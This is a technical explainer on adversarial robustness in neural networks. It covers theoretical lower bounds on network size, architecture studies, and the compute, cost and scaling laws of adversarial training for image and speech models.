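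Their theorem puts a floor under this constant. It concerns a family of functions with $p$ adjustable parameters and a training set of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions. The labels are noisy, so that even the best possible predictor has an average squared error of $\sigma^2$. If a function's squared error on the training points is lower than that by some amount $\tau$, it must have memorised part of the noise. With high probability, every such function in the family has

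$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where the symbol $\gtrsim$ hides a constant and some logarithmic factors.

The core of the proof is short if we assume that the labels are coin flips, +1 or −1, and that the function must match them exactly.

1. In many high-dimensional distributions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. This property is isoperimetry. Because of it, at least one of the outputs +1 and −1 has a probability of at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$.
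2. About half of the $n$ labels call for that rare output, so the chance that one fixed function matches all the labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$, ignoring constants in the exponent.
3. With $N$ functions to choose from, the chance that any of them matches is at most $N e^{-nd/L^2}$.
4. A family with $p$ parameters of limited size contains about $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, again ignoring logarithms. A match is therefore very unlikely unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to $L \ge \sqrt{nd/p}$.

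Extra parameters thus help because they supply more functions to try, and so a better chance that a smooth one happens to fit.

CIFAR-10 has $n = 50{,}000$ training images with $d = 3{,}072$ dimensions each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. For a network with $p$ parameters, the Lipschitz constant has a lower bound of roughly $\sqrt{nd/p}$, which is about 2.1 for a WideResNet with 36 million parameters and about 0.76 for one with 266 million. Halving this bound takes four times as many parameters. By the classical rule of thumb, fitting $n$ points takes about $n$ parameters, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant around 1 takes about $nd$, or $d$ times as many.

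### How far to trust the numbers

These figures leave out the constants, which matter a great deal. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, proved a version with every constant explicit, though not optimised. This version multiplies the square root by $\tau/512$, and the logarithmic terms lower the result further. With labels between −1 and 1, $\tau$ is at most 1, so the proven lower bound on the smaller WideResNet's Lipschitz constant is roughly 0.004. This is too low to rule out anything of interest, since a function that outputs −1 at one image and +1 at another a distance of 1 away already has a Lipschitz constant of at least 2. The law is therefore useful for showing how the size requirement grows with the data, but much less useful for judging a particular network.

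The scale of the data also matters, because the theorem assumes inputs of size about 1. If we shrink the cube of all possible CIFAR-10 images until its diagonal is 1, changing every pixel value by 8/255 moves an image by 0.031. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 30 can withstand that change. With the unknown constants set to 1, the law would require only about 170,000 parameters. Real pictures take up much less of the cube, which raises the requirement because, as Bubeck and Sellke note, data on a sphere of radius $r$ behave as if they had $d/r^2$ dimensions. But it isn't clear what $r$ should be for photographs.

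Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with real experiments, in an exercise they call highly speculative. MNIST digits vary in far fewer ways than 784 pixels would allow, so they replaced $d$ with an effective dimension between 15 and 150. The law then predicts 1 to 10 million parameters, whereas Mądry and colleagues got good robustness with 200,000 to 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke consider this far more accurate than the rule of one parameter per training point, which would give 60,000 for MNIST's 60,000 training images. The law does better at the upper end of the observed range, but 200,000 is proportionally closer to 60,000 than to 1 million.

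For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke predicted that good robust networks would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, when the robustly trained networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They suggest that robust ImageNet models may not exist yet simply because nobody has trained a big enough network. But the estimate is fragile. It uses 14 million images, while robustness research normally trains on a subset of 1.28 million, which would cut the prediction about tenfold. It also assumes an effective dimension in the thousands. Bubeck and Sellke cite a measurement of about 40, which would reduce the prediction for 14 million images to 560 million parameters. They warn that such measurements may be too low for this purpose, for the same reason that the radius $r$ matters.

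### What the law assumes and leaves open

The theorem needs parameters of limited size, noisy labels, and data that satisfy isoperimetry or consist of several groups that each do. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) covers arbitrary bounded data, but its bound is weaker. By Peter's account, the bound for networks with limited weights is proportional to $\sqrt{n/p}$, so a smooth fit would require about $n$ parameters, without the factor of 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

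The noise assumption fits poorly with a dataset whose labels are mostly right. Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the hard images, the few per cent that good ordinary networks get wrong, as noise. They also point out that the law applies only to networks that fit the training data more closely than the noise level, so stopping the training early could avoid the need for a larger network.

The original theorem covers functions that output a single number. Peter extends it to vector outputs, such as a list of ten class scores, and to training samples that are not independent. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) gives a similar result for classifiers, which also need on the order of $nd$ parameters to both fit the data well and make stable, confident predictions.

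None of these results shows that a large network will be robust. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, in which training adjusts only the last layer and the earlier weights stay random. In the setting they study, these models are not robust at any size.

The law also concerns the training images, whereas robust accuracy is measured on new ones, and a network can do well on the first and badly on the second. To show that their bound is nearly the best possible, Bubeck and Sellke construct a function with $n(d+1)$ parameters, about 154 million for CIFAR-10. It stores every training image and places a smooth bump of the right sign around each. This function fits the training set perfectly and has a small Lipschitz constant, which makes it robust. But it outputs zero at any input further than 1 from all the stored images. With evenly spread high-dimensional data,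 that includes nearly every new input, so the function cannot classify them.

Bubeck and Sellke call the connection to robust test accuracy a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) attempts to solve it. The paper proves that if a sufficiently smooth function fits the training data below the noise level, its robust loss on new data must exceed its robust loss on the training data. However, the Lipschitz bound it carries over to the robust setting is of order $n^{1/d}$, which is about 1.004 for CIFAR-10. This bound doesn't depend on the number of parameters, $p$, so it doesn't show how large a network should be.

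### How many parameters does robust fitting take?

Another line of theory counts parameters directly instead of using the Lipschitz constant. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) study ReLU networks that must give the right label everywhere within a ball around each of $N$ training points. The number of parameters they need depends on a ratio $\rho$, the radius of the ball divided by half the smallest distance between two points with different labels. In the three-point example, with distance measured by the largest coordinate change, $\rho$ equals ε, and a straight line was enough at 0.4 but not at 0.8.

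At $\rho = 0$ the task is ordinary memorisation, which takes on the order of $\sqrt{N}$ parameters, plus some for the input layer. This is fewer than one per point because weights of unlimited precision, which the universal law excludes, can each store information about several labels. Kim and colleagues show that robustness requires no extra parameters as long as $\rho$ is below $1/(5N\sqrt{d})$. For CIFAR-10, this threshold is about 0.00000007, which is far too small to matter in practice.

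Larger ratios $\rho$ require larger networks. For a specially constructed dataset, the first hidden layer must have at least $\rho^2 \min(N-1, d)$ units. With $N = 50{,}000$, $d = 3{,}072$ and $\rho = 0.5$, that means 768 units with 3,072 weights each, or about 2.4 million parameters in the first layer. With the usual per-pixel budget, the first layer needs all 3,072 units once $\rho$ exceeds 0.5.

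The number of parameters proven necessary is still far smaller than the number proven sufficient. The construction for $\rho = 0.5$ uses on the order of $Nd^2\rho^4$ parameters, or about 29 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. The lower bounds also come from worst-case datasets and layers in which every unit receives every pixel. Photographs may be easier, and image networks save parameters by applying the same filter across the whole picture.

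### Where the parameters go

In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) found that a network's robustness depends on where its parameters are as well as how many it has. A WideResNet processes an image in three stages, each a stack of blocks that works at a coarser resolution than the one before. The standard version, WRN-34-10, has five blocks per stage. The researchers adversarially trained all 125 combinations of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks in each stage on CIFAR-10, and tested them with 20-step PGD at 8/255.

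Some networks with 20 million parameters were more robust than networks with over 80 million. Among those with about 20 million, robust accuracy varied by about 6 points, and the five best all had only 1 or 3 blocks in the last stage. The most robust had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages and half as many parameters as the standard design, which ranked 45th. Removing blocks from either of the first two stages of the standard network made it less robust. Removing them from the last stage made it more robust, but deleting that stage altogether lowered robust accuracy by 2 points.

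Narrowing the last stage worked about as well as shortening it and saved more parameters. Huang and colleagues took a version with 40% of the usual width in the last stage and scaled the whole network up and down.

| Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 million | 80.6% | 50.9% |
| 4.27 million | 84.3% | 54.1% |
| 17.05 million | 87.0% | 55.0% |
| 38.33 million | 87.7% | 55.3% |
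| 68.12 million | 88.1% | 55.4% |

Size helps here, but with quickly diminishing returns. Increasing the network from 1 to 4 million parameters raised robust accuracy by 3.2 points, while increasing it from 17 to 68 million raised it by 0.4. The network with 4.27 million parameters was more robust than the standard WRN-34-10, which has about ten times as many.

The new shape's advantage is smaller under AutoAttack. With about 67 million parameters, it scored 50.0% after PGD training and 53.5% after TRADES, while a standard WideResNet of the same size scored 49.2% and 51.8%. Differences this small could be partly due to chance. DenseNet-121, a design in which each layer also receives the outputs of many earlier ones, scored 50.3% after PGD training with just 7 million parameters. More data made a bigger difference. With 500,000 additional training images and a training method suited to them,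 both WideResNets reached about 61%.

Fewer parameters don't always mean less computation. One network that Huang and colleagues tried had a short, narrow last stage but more blocks in the first two stages, and it needed twice the FLOPs of the standard design. Early stages work at a higher resolution, so each filter is applied at more positions.

Other studies of width and depth have produced conflicting results. Bubeck and Sellke write that experiments have consistently found that making networks larger greatly improves robustness. Huang and colleagues cite some studies that recommend deeper and wider networks, others that found only limited gains from extra parameters, and one that found wider networks less stable under perturbation.

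These findings may be easier to reconcile if we consider correctness and stability separately, as TRADES does. When Huang and colleagues shrank their networks, the outputs became more stable, but the smallest network lost a lot of clean accuracy. A larger network can therefore be correct more often but less stable. Whether it is more robust overall depends on the starting size, the shape and the training method.

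Huang and colleagues also prove that, for networks with random weights, an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant grows with width and grows exponentially with depth. This looks like the opposite of the universal law, in which more parameters allow a smaller constant. But the two results are compatible. The law limits how smooth the best available fit can be, while the other bound limits how rough a random network can be. A larger network has room for a smoother function, and training still has to find it. (Taken at face value, the law even favours depth, since the bound for a network with $D$ layers is weaker by a factor of $\sqrt{D}$. Bubeck and Sellke show that this advantage all but vanishes if the layers' weights stay under reasonable control.)

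### Does size help without adversarial training?

Since most networks in use have never seen an adversarial example in training, it would be convenient if size alone made them robust. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, seem at first to show that it does. They tested 36 image models, with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, and fitted a line to the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of correctly classified images that the models got wrong after alteration:

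$$\text{ASR} = -13.39\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters}) + 141.18$$

On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in parameters lowers the attack success rate by 13.4 percentage points. The line gives a rate of 42% for ResNet-50, which has 25.6 million parameters, and 20% for DINOv2-G, which has 1.14 billion and was trained on unlabelled images. DINOv2-G's measured rate was lower, at 10.3%.

Larger models usually train on more images, so the extra data could explain their robustness. When Zimmerli and colleagues included both size and data in the formula, a tenfold increase in size still lowered the attack success rate by 12.5 points, while a tenfold increase in data lowered it by only 0.5. The four DINOv2 models are clearer evidence, because they all trained on the same 142 million images and the larger ones were more robust. Size itself therefore probably improves robustness to these attacks.

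But these attacks are very different from PGD. They consist of random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast and brightness, semi-transparent geometric masks, manipulated objects, standard image corruptions, and artistic renditions of the same classes. Many of these changes are much larger than 8/255, but none were chosen using a model's gradients. The fitted line therefore describes how often a model fails on difficult pictures, while robust accuracy has to hold for the worst perturbation within the budget. Zimmerli and colleagues acknowledge this and leave gradient-based attacks to future work. For those attacks, the 3.5% that Mądry and colleagues measured on their widened but ordinarily trained network is a better guide to what size alone can do.

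Training could substitute for size even against the masks. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 for three passes over ImageNet with half the images masked, without adding parameters. Its accuracy on masked images was then about as close to human accuracy as that of DINOv2-B, which has more than three times as many parameters. The training also protected it against masks of other shapes and sizes, but not against masks in colours it had not seen in training.

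## How much does adversarial training cost?

Most of the extra computation per image in adversarial training comes from the attack steps, and we can measure it in forward passes. Ordinary training takes about as much computation per image as three forward passes, one for the forward pass itself and two for the backward pass. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The backward pass computes two products, $g x^\top$, which is the gradient for the weights, and $W^\top g$, which carries the gradient back to the previous layer. Each takes about as many multiplications as computing $Wx$ in the forward pass.

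An attack step changes the pixels but not the weights, so it only needs to compute $W^\top g$ at each layer. With the backward pass halved, the step takes about as much compute as two forward passes. Training with $k$ steps of PGD and then updating the weights on the altered image therefore takes as much compute as $2k + 3$ forward passes. With ten steps, that is 23 forward passes, or 7.7 times as much compute as ordinary training.

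TRADES costs a little more because it also uses the unaltered image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured their training loop with a FLOP counter and found that it takes 27 forward passes per image, nine times the ordinary cost. The ten attack steps take 20 of them. One more computes the output on the clean image, which the attack needs for comparison. The loss then takes two forward passes, one for each version of the image, and the backward pass through both versions takes four. (A more careful program could save one by reusing the clean output.)

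Other papers say that $k$ attack steps multiply the compute needed for training by $k+1$. Like Debenedetti and colleagues, they count each step as a full forward and backward pass. Each step therefore takes as much compute as three forward passes, the same as an ordinary update. This count is right for a program that computes the weight gradients during the attack and discards them.

| Training method | Forward passes per image | Multiple of ordinary training | Multiple if the attack also computes weight gradients |
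|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM (one step) | 5 | 1.7 | 2 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 17 | 5.7 | 8 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 23 | 7.7 | 11 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 27 | 9 | 12.3 |

### From forward passes to FLOPs

For WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with ten-step TRADES, Bartoldson and colleagues found that the whole computation follows a simple rule:

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 7822\,N D,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of images the network trains on, counting repeats. In more than 9,000 measurements, covering 233 combinations of network and dataset, the rule was never off by more than 1%.

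Developers of language models use a similar rule with 6 in place of 7,822. Their $D$ counts tokens, the word fragments the model reads. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the forward pass takes 2 FLOPs per weight. The backward pass adds 4, for a total of 6.

A WideResNet uses each weight many more times because it slides every filter across the picture. Its first stage works on a grid of 32×32 positions, its second on 16×16 and its third on 8×8, so a weight takes part in 1,024, 256 or 64 multiplications per image. The number of filters doubles from one stage to the next, which roughly quadruples the number of weights. Out of every 21 weights, about 1 is in the first stage, 4 are in the second and 16 are in the third. The average number of positions per weight is therefore

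$$\frac{1 \times 1024 + 4 \times 256 + 16 \times 64}{21} \approx 146.$$

A forward pass takes about 293 FLOPs per weight, counting a multiplication and an addition at each position. The WideResNets that Debenedetti and colleagues tested have nearly the same ratio, with 10.5 GFLOPs for 36 million parameters, or 292 FLOPs per parameter. Multiplying 293 by 27 gives about 7,900, which is within about 1% of the measured constant.

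The constant 7,822 is about 1,300 times as large as 6, but adversarial training accounts for only a factor of nine. The remaining factor of about 145 comes from reusing the weights, which also happens in ordinary training of the same network. The constant would change with the image size, the network design or the number of attack steps. With five-step TRADES, for example, it would be about 4,900.

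Take a WideResNet with 79 million parameters and train it on 100 million images:

$$7822 \times (7.9 \times 10^7) \times 10^8 \approx 6 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOPs}.$$

A more traditional run, with 36 million parameters and 100 passes (epochs) over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, takes $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations. The bigger run takes 44 times as much compute, mostly because it trains on 20 times as many images.

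### What the multiplier leaves out

CIFAR-10 has far fewer than 100 million training images, so developers generate the rest. Bartoldson and colleagues' most robust network trained on 300 million different synthetic images and processed 500 million in all, counting repeats. Uncompressed, the 300 million take up more than 900 gigabytes.

The $7822ND$ rule covers the compute for training on these images but not for generating them. Debenedetti and colleagues also leave out generation, arguing that it is negligible and that many training runs can share the images. That is reasonable for their experiments, which reused one set of a million images, but less clearly so when a run sees each image only once or twice. The generators are diffusion models, which start from noise and clean it up step by step, and the three best took 18 or 20 steps per image. If a step takes about as much compute as one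 forward pass of the classifier, making an image takes around 20 forward passes, compared with 27 for training on it once. Using fewer steps makes the images worse. For one generator, going from 20 steps to 5 raised the FID, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, from 1.8 to 35.5.

Longer schedules require more computation even without new images. Debenedetti and colleagues tried both the usual 100 epochs and a 400-epoch schedule, which takes four times as much. With the long schedule, they also averaged the weights. The program keeps a second copy of the network, moves its weights 0.5% of the way towards the current weights after every update, and uses this smoother copy as the final network. Averaging takes little arithmetic but doubles the memory needed for the weights, which adds about a gigabyte for their largest network. They also tested GELU, a smooth alternative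 to the ReLU that needs about 1.5 times the memory.

Training for longer can also make a network less robust on new images, even as its robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. This is called robust overfitting. A large gap between the two accuracies is a warning sign, but it doesn't by itself show that robustness on new images has started to fall. When Luo and colleagues trained one WideResNet design with six existing methods, robust accuracy was 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the training images than on the test images for CIFAR-10, and 13 to 20 points higher for ImageNet.

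The usual remedy is early stopping, in which the developer keeps attacking held-out images during training and saves the version of the network that does best. Debenedetti and colleagues did this with 40 steps of PGD on part of the test set. Forty steps take about as much compute as 80 forward passes per image. Checking 1,000 images after every epoch adds about 6% to the compute for ten-step TRADES, and checking all 10,000 test images would add almost 60%. Any epochs run after the best one also add to the total. Picking the best version on test images slightly inflates the final score, so a careful developer sets aside separate images for this.

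Somebody also has to find settings that work. Bartoldson and colleagues ran a preliminary study to choose the learning rate and the batch size (the number of images per update), and the best values depended on the size of the dataset. Copying a published recipe doesn't always reproduce its results. Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt one from the paper and its released code, but their network reached 59.9% accuracy under AutoAttack instead of the reported 63.6%, and they couldn't find out why. Their whole study took 320 training runs and more than 10,000 hours of time on GPUs, the processors most people use to train networks. A product team wouldn't need hundreds of runs, but it should plan for more than one.

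Testing also takes a lot of compute. An image that survives AutoAttack has been through all 5,000 queries of Square Attack and 1,000 gradient steps. One gradient attack runs for 100 steps, and the other runs for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes. Counting each gradient step as two forward passes, that is about 7,000 forward passes per image, not including the search for the smallest successful change. If 6,000 of the 10,000 test images survive, they need at least 42 million forward passes, about as many as 31 epochs of ten-step TRADES on CIFAR-10. This adds about 31% to the compute for a 100-epoch run, but well under 1% to the compute for a run on 500 million images. For most of their measurements, Bartoldson and colleagues used a 40-step attack instead, which they describe as needing much less compute and which gives accuracies only about 1% higher.

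### GPU-hours and money

To convert FLOPs into money, we need a GPU's speed and its rental price. Bartoldson and colleagues convert a huge hypothetical run into years, and their figures imply about $4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs per second on an H100, a data-centre GPU. At that speed, a run of $10^{21}$ FLOPs takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 700 hours, on one GPU. Rental prices vary with the provider and the contract, but at an assumed $3 an hour, the run costs about $2,100.

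The speed is optimistic, since it is not far below the chip's theoretical maximum and real programs spend time waiting for data and memory. Luo and colleagues report that TRADES takes 0.161 hours per epoch for a WideResNet with 36 million parameters on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer card, so a hundred epochs take 16 hours. The rule gives $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs for this run, which means the card averaged only about $2.4 \times 10^{13}$ per second and suggests how large the shortfall can be. An H100 is faster, so the ranges below run from the optimistic speed to a tenth of it.

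| WideResNet on CIFAR-10 | Images processed | FLOPs | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 million parameters | 5 million | $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ | 1–10 | $3–30 |
| 79 million parameters | 100 million | $6.2 \times 10^{19}$ | 43–430 | $130–1,300 |
| 366 million parameters | 500 million | $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ | 1,000–10,000 | $3,000–30,000 |

The last row is the most robust network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained. All their experiments together took more than $10^{22}$ FLOPs, or at least $21,000 at the optimistic speed. They estimate that training a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, the smallest of Meta's original Llama models, takes $4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs. Their most robust network, which only sorts thumbnails into ten classes, took about a twenty-eighth as much computation as this small general-purpose language model. That seems like a lot for such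 a narrow task, and the next section covers what the extra computation gains.

A company that ships a product to many customers can easily afford $30,000 once, but a university group with a single GPU would need nearly 14 months to complete 10,000 GPU-hours of training. Cost also limits the evidence. One 400-epoch run took Debenedetti and colleagues more than 16 days on four V100s, an older data-centre GPU, and they give this as a reason for not repeating their runs or moving to ImageNet. Their results therefore have no confidence intervals.

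### ImageNet

Much of adversarial training's reputation for being expensive comes from work on ImageNet. *Beneficial Perturbation Network for Defending Adversarial Examples* (Wen, Rios and Itti, 2020) cites one early project that used 53 P100 GPUs and another that used 100 V100s. The number of GPUs alone doesn't determine the cost, because adding more shortens training without reducing the total computation, but each day of training on 100 GPUs uses 2,400 GPU-hours.

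It is tempting to blame the size of the pictures. At 224×224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet, a picture holds 49 times as many values as one from CIFAR-10, and running the same network over it at full resolution would take about 49 times the arithmetic. But most ImageNet networks shrink the picture in their first few layers. ResNet-50 needs about 8 GFLOPs per picture, which is less than the 10.5 that the 36-million-parameter WideResNet spends on a thumbnail. (Wen and colleagues list only 51 million FLOPs for ResNet-50. That is two per parameter, so their count seems to have missed the reuse of weights.)

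The number of pictures makes more difference. Training for fifty epochs on ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures means processing 64 million. With ten-step PGD, ResNet-50 would need about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, roughly eight times the traditional CIFAR-10 run in the table but less than a hundredth of the largest CIFAR-10 run. Bigger networks and longer attacks would take more computation.

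Current projects use much less hardware than the early ones. Luo and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks on two H100s for 50 epochs. Their GPUs were newer, and they used an attack of only two steps, which cuts plain PGD training from 23 forward passes per image to 7. They chose two steps as a compromise between efficiency and stable training. A later section covers how far such reductions can go.

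### Speech recognition

In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) timed adversarial training on speech recognisers. They fine-tuned public models, meaning they trained them a little further, on about 30 hours of Polish recordings. The attack added faint noise to each recording in ten steps. All the runs fitted on a single RTX 4090.

| Model | Training | Hours per epoch | Peak memory |
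|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-Medium | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.42 | 17.2 GB |
| Whisper-Medium | Adversarial fine-tuning | 2.91 | 18.9 GB |
| Wav2Vec2-Large | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.14 | 18.1 GB |
| Wav2Vec2-Large | Adversarial fine-tuning | 1.00 | 18.4 GB |

Adversarial fine-tuning took about seven times as long for both models. Counting forward passes predicts a factor of 8.7 if each update uses both the clean and the altered recording. The measured factor is probably lower because some work, such as loading audio and updating the weights, happens once per batch however many attack steps there are. Memory rose by 10% for Whisper and 2% for Wav2Vec2, which shows that adversarial training doesn't have to double memory use. Wen and colleagues had argued that the ImageNet projects needed at least double the memory, to store the adversarial examples alongside the clean ones.

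Four epochs of adversarial fine-tuning were enough for Whisper, so training took under 12 hours, compared with 1.7 hours for ordinary fine-tuning. Nafez and colleagues tested the results with attacks prepared on the public Whisper model. The word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken, fell from 86.7% after ordinary fine-tuning to 44.0% after adversarial fine-tuning. On clean recordings, it rose from 9.6% to 12.9%. In their own method, training also includes attacks on the public model and a term that keeps the network's internal representations stable. This training took 20.8 hours, and the error rate was 24.2% under attack and 12.0% on clean recordings.

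Adversarial training added little time because it was used only for fine-tuning. The models had already gained their general ability with speech in a long first stage of training, which did not include this defence. The sevenfold increase therefore applied only to a job of less than two hours.

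## How much more robustness does more compute buy?

The largest CIFAR-10 run in the table of costs used a thousand times as much compute as the smallest. To find out how much robustness such an increase adds, two groups each trained hundreds of networks with different amounts of compute and fitted a curve to the results.

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 WideResNets. They varied the network's size, the loss (plain PGD training or TRADES), the activation function, the number of attack steps, the length of training, and whether the data included a million generated images. They then divided the range of training FLOPs into 19 bins, kept the most robust network in each bin, and fitted a power law to the winners' accuracy under AutoAttack:

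$$\text{accuracy} = C \times \text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

Ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by $10^{0.01} \approx 1.023$, which raises 70% to about 71.6%. Doubling the compute adds only half a point. Going from 70% to 90% would take about 80 billion times the compute.

That last figure is very uncertain. The exponent has only one significant digit, so its true value could be between 0.005 and 0.015. Ten times the compute would then raise 70% to between 70.8% and 72.5%, but reaching 90% could take between 20 million and $10^{22}$ times the compute. The fit is also loose, with an R² of 0.76 (1 would be a perfect fit). Since a power law has no upper limit, this one would eventually predict accuracies above 100%. It is best read as a summary of the runs, which span about two orders of magnitude in compute.

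The low exponent partly reflects how the study used its extra compute. No network trained on more than about 1.05 million different images, so extra compute meant a larger network, more attack steps or more passes over the same images. Debenedetti and colleagues also trained a model to predict a network's robust accuracy from its settings, and the most useful predictors were the generated images, the loss and the number of parameters. In runs that used generated images, accuracy rose faster with compute and network size mattered more.

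### Electricity and emissions

Debenedetti and colleagues sampled the power draw of their GPUs during training and multiplied the average by the running time. They added 58% for cooling and other overheads, then assumed $0.12 and 566 grams of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour. Electricity cost and emissions both grew as compute to the power 0.95 (R² = 0.95), so ten times the compute uses 8.9 times the electricity.

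In any kind of training, electricity use roughly follows the amount of arithmetic because a busy GPU draws fairly steady power, so this second exponent is not specific to adversarial training. Cost and emissions are each essentially electricity use multiplied by a constant, so they aren't independent findings. The unusual result here is how little the extra electricity improves accuracy.

The electricity cost and emissions are modest for a single network. If each card draws 300 watts, the 16-day run on four V100s uses about 730 kilowatt-hours, including overheads, which costs $87 and emits roughly 410 kilograms of CO₂. Using ten times the compute would add about $780 and 3.7 tonnes of CO₂, for one or two more points of robust accuracy.

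### A law with a floor

Bartoldson and colleagues gave their networks far more data. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images. The networks saw nearly every image only once. The images came from seven versions of the generators, with FIDs from 1.65 (the most realistic) to 35.5. They then fitted the test loss under a 40-step attack with a formula borrowed from research on language models:

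$$L = \frac{A}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.23}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first term is the loss due to the network being too small, and the second is the loss due to having too few images. $E$ is a floor that neither can lower. $A$ is 6.69, while the other two constants depend on the quality of the images:

$$B = 9.89\,(1+\text{FID})^{-0.28}, \qquad E = 0.48\,(1+\text{FID})^{0.16}$$

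Less realistic images raise the floor and leave less for extra images to gain.

The compute used in a training run is proportional to $N \times D$, so each compute budget has a best split between network size $N$ and number of images $D$. Because the two exponents are almost equal, the best split is nearly even, with $N$ growing as $\text{compute}^{0.48}$ and $D$ as $\text{compute}^{0.52}$. With ten times the compute, the best choice is a network about 3 times as large, trained on 3.3 times as many images. For the least realistic images, a simpler fitting method gave exponents of 0.73 for $N$ and 0.27 for $D$, which favours larger networks much more strongly.

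By this standard, the previous record-holder on CIFAR-10, with about 266 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it trained on. It scored 70.69% under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a 79-million-parameter network on more images, which scored 71.59%. Their largest run trained the 366-million-parameter network in the table of costs, which scored 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images.

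They converted predicted loss $L$ to accuracy with a straight line fitted to their own networks, $\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$. With perfect images (an FID of 0) and unlimited compute, the predicted loss falls to 0.48 and accuracy levels off at 89.8%, which is their predicted plateau near 90%. With their best real generator, the same formulas give a plateau of only 83.7%.

The table gives the results of these formulas for several budgets, using the best split for each. The last column shows a power law with an exponent of 0.01, as in the first study, starting from the same accuracy. All figures are for the slightly weaker 40-step attack.

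| Training FLOPs | Best real generator (FID 1.65) | Perfect images (FID 0) | Power law, exponent 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{21}$ | 73.3% | 77.8% | 73.3% |
| $10^{22}$ | 75.7% | 80.6% | 75.0% |
| $10^{23}$ | 77.6% | 82.8% | 76.8% |
| $10^{25}$ | 80.2% | 85.7% | 80.4% |
| $10^{30}$ | 82.8% | 88.7% | 90.2% |
| Unlimited | 83.7% | 89.8% | no limit |

The two laws nearly agree up to $10^{25}$ FLOPs, about 7,000 times the compute of the record run. Beyond that, one law predicts slower improvement because it includes a floor. At $10^{21}$ FLOPs, switching to perfect images would improve robustness about as much as using a hundred times more compute, but no current generator can produce such images.

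### How far to trust the plateau

The two studies differ in several ways that affect how far their curves can be extended.

| | Debenedetti and colleagues | Bartoldson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 36–266 million | 6–316 million |
| Different training images | up to 1.05 million | 5–100 million |
| Attack steps in training | 1–10 | 10 |
| What the curve fits | best AutoAttack accuracy at each budget | loss under a 40-step attack |
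| Upper limit on accuracy | none | set by the fitted floor |
| Most robust network | 60.14% | 73.71% |

The networks overlap in size, so size can't explain the gap of more than 13 points in the last row. The difference in training data is a much more likely reason.

Bartoldson and colleagues have good evidence that their formula works near the range they tested. It predicted the losses for two image generators left out of the fit, and the settings they derived from it beat the existing record. They also left out networks with under 100 million parameters that had trained on more than 10 million good images, because these did worse than the formula predicted. Including these runs barely changed the fitted values, but the formula probably overestimates how well very small networks do.

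The evidence for the plateau is weaker because the formula assumes a floor. The researchers also fitted a plain power law, with no floor, to the lowest loss at each compute budget. For one of their better generators, it predicts a loss of 0.50 (88% accuracy) at $10^{25}$ FLOPs, while the formula with a floor predicts 0.61 (80%). A third formula, which allows for overfitting to poor images, lowers the plateau for perfect images to about 87%. Runs of up to about $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs are too small to show which formula is right.

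The study's best-known estimate is that human performance on this test would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end GPUs. The fitted values imply a network of nearly 3 trillion parameters and about 45 trillion perfect images. This extends the curve more than nine orders of magnitude beyond the runs used to fit it. The curve is also so flat there that a small change in the target greatly changes the compute needed. At $10^{27}$ FLOPs, a thousandth of the compute, the predicted accuracy is 87.4%, only 1.3 points lower. The figure is good evidence that nobody will reach 90% by adding compute to current methods, but it isn't a meaningful estimate of the compute needed to get there.

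### Attacks that change what the picture shows

A budget of 8/255 is supposed to be too small to change an image's correct label. If it sometimes does, even a perfect classifier would be marked wrong on those images, which could explain part of the floor. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their record network got wrong under AutoAttack, including about 632 that it gets wrong without an attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions, and the three people then classified the originals. The people's accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked versions, and each person's fell by at least 21%.

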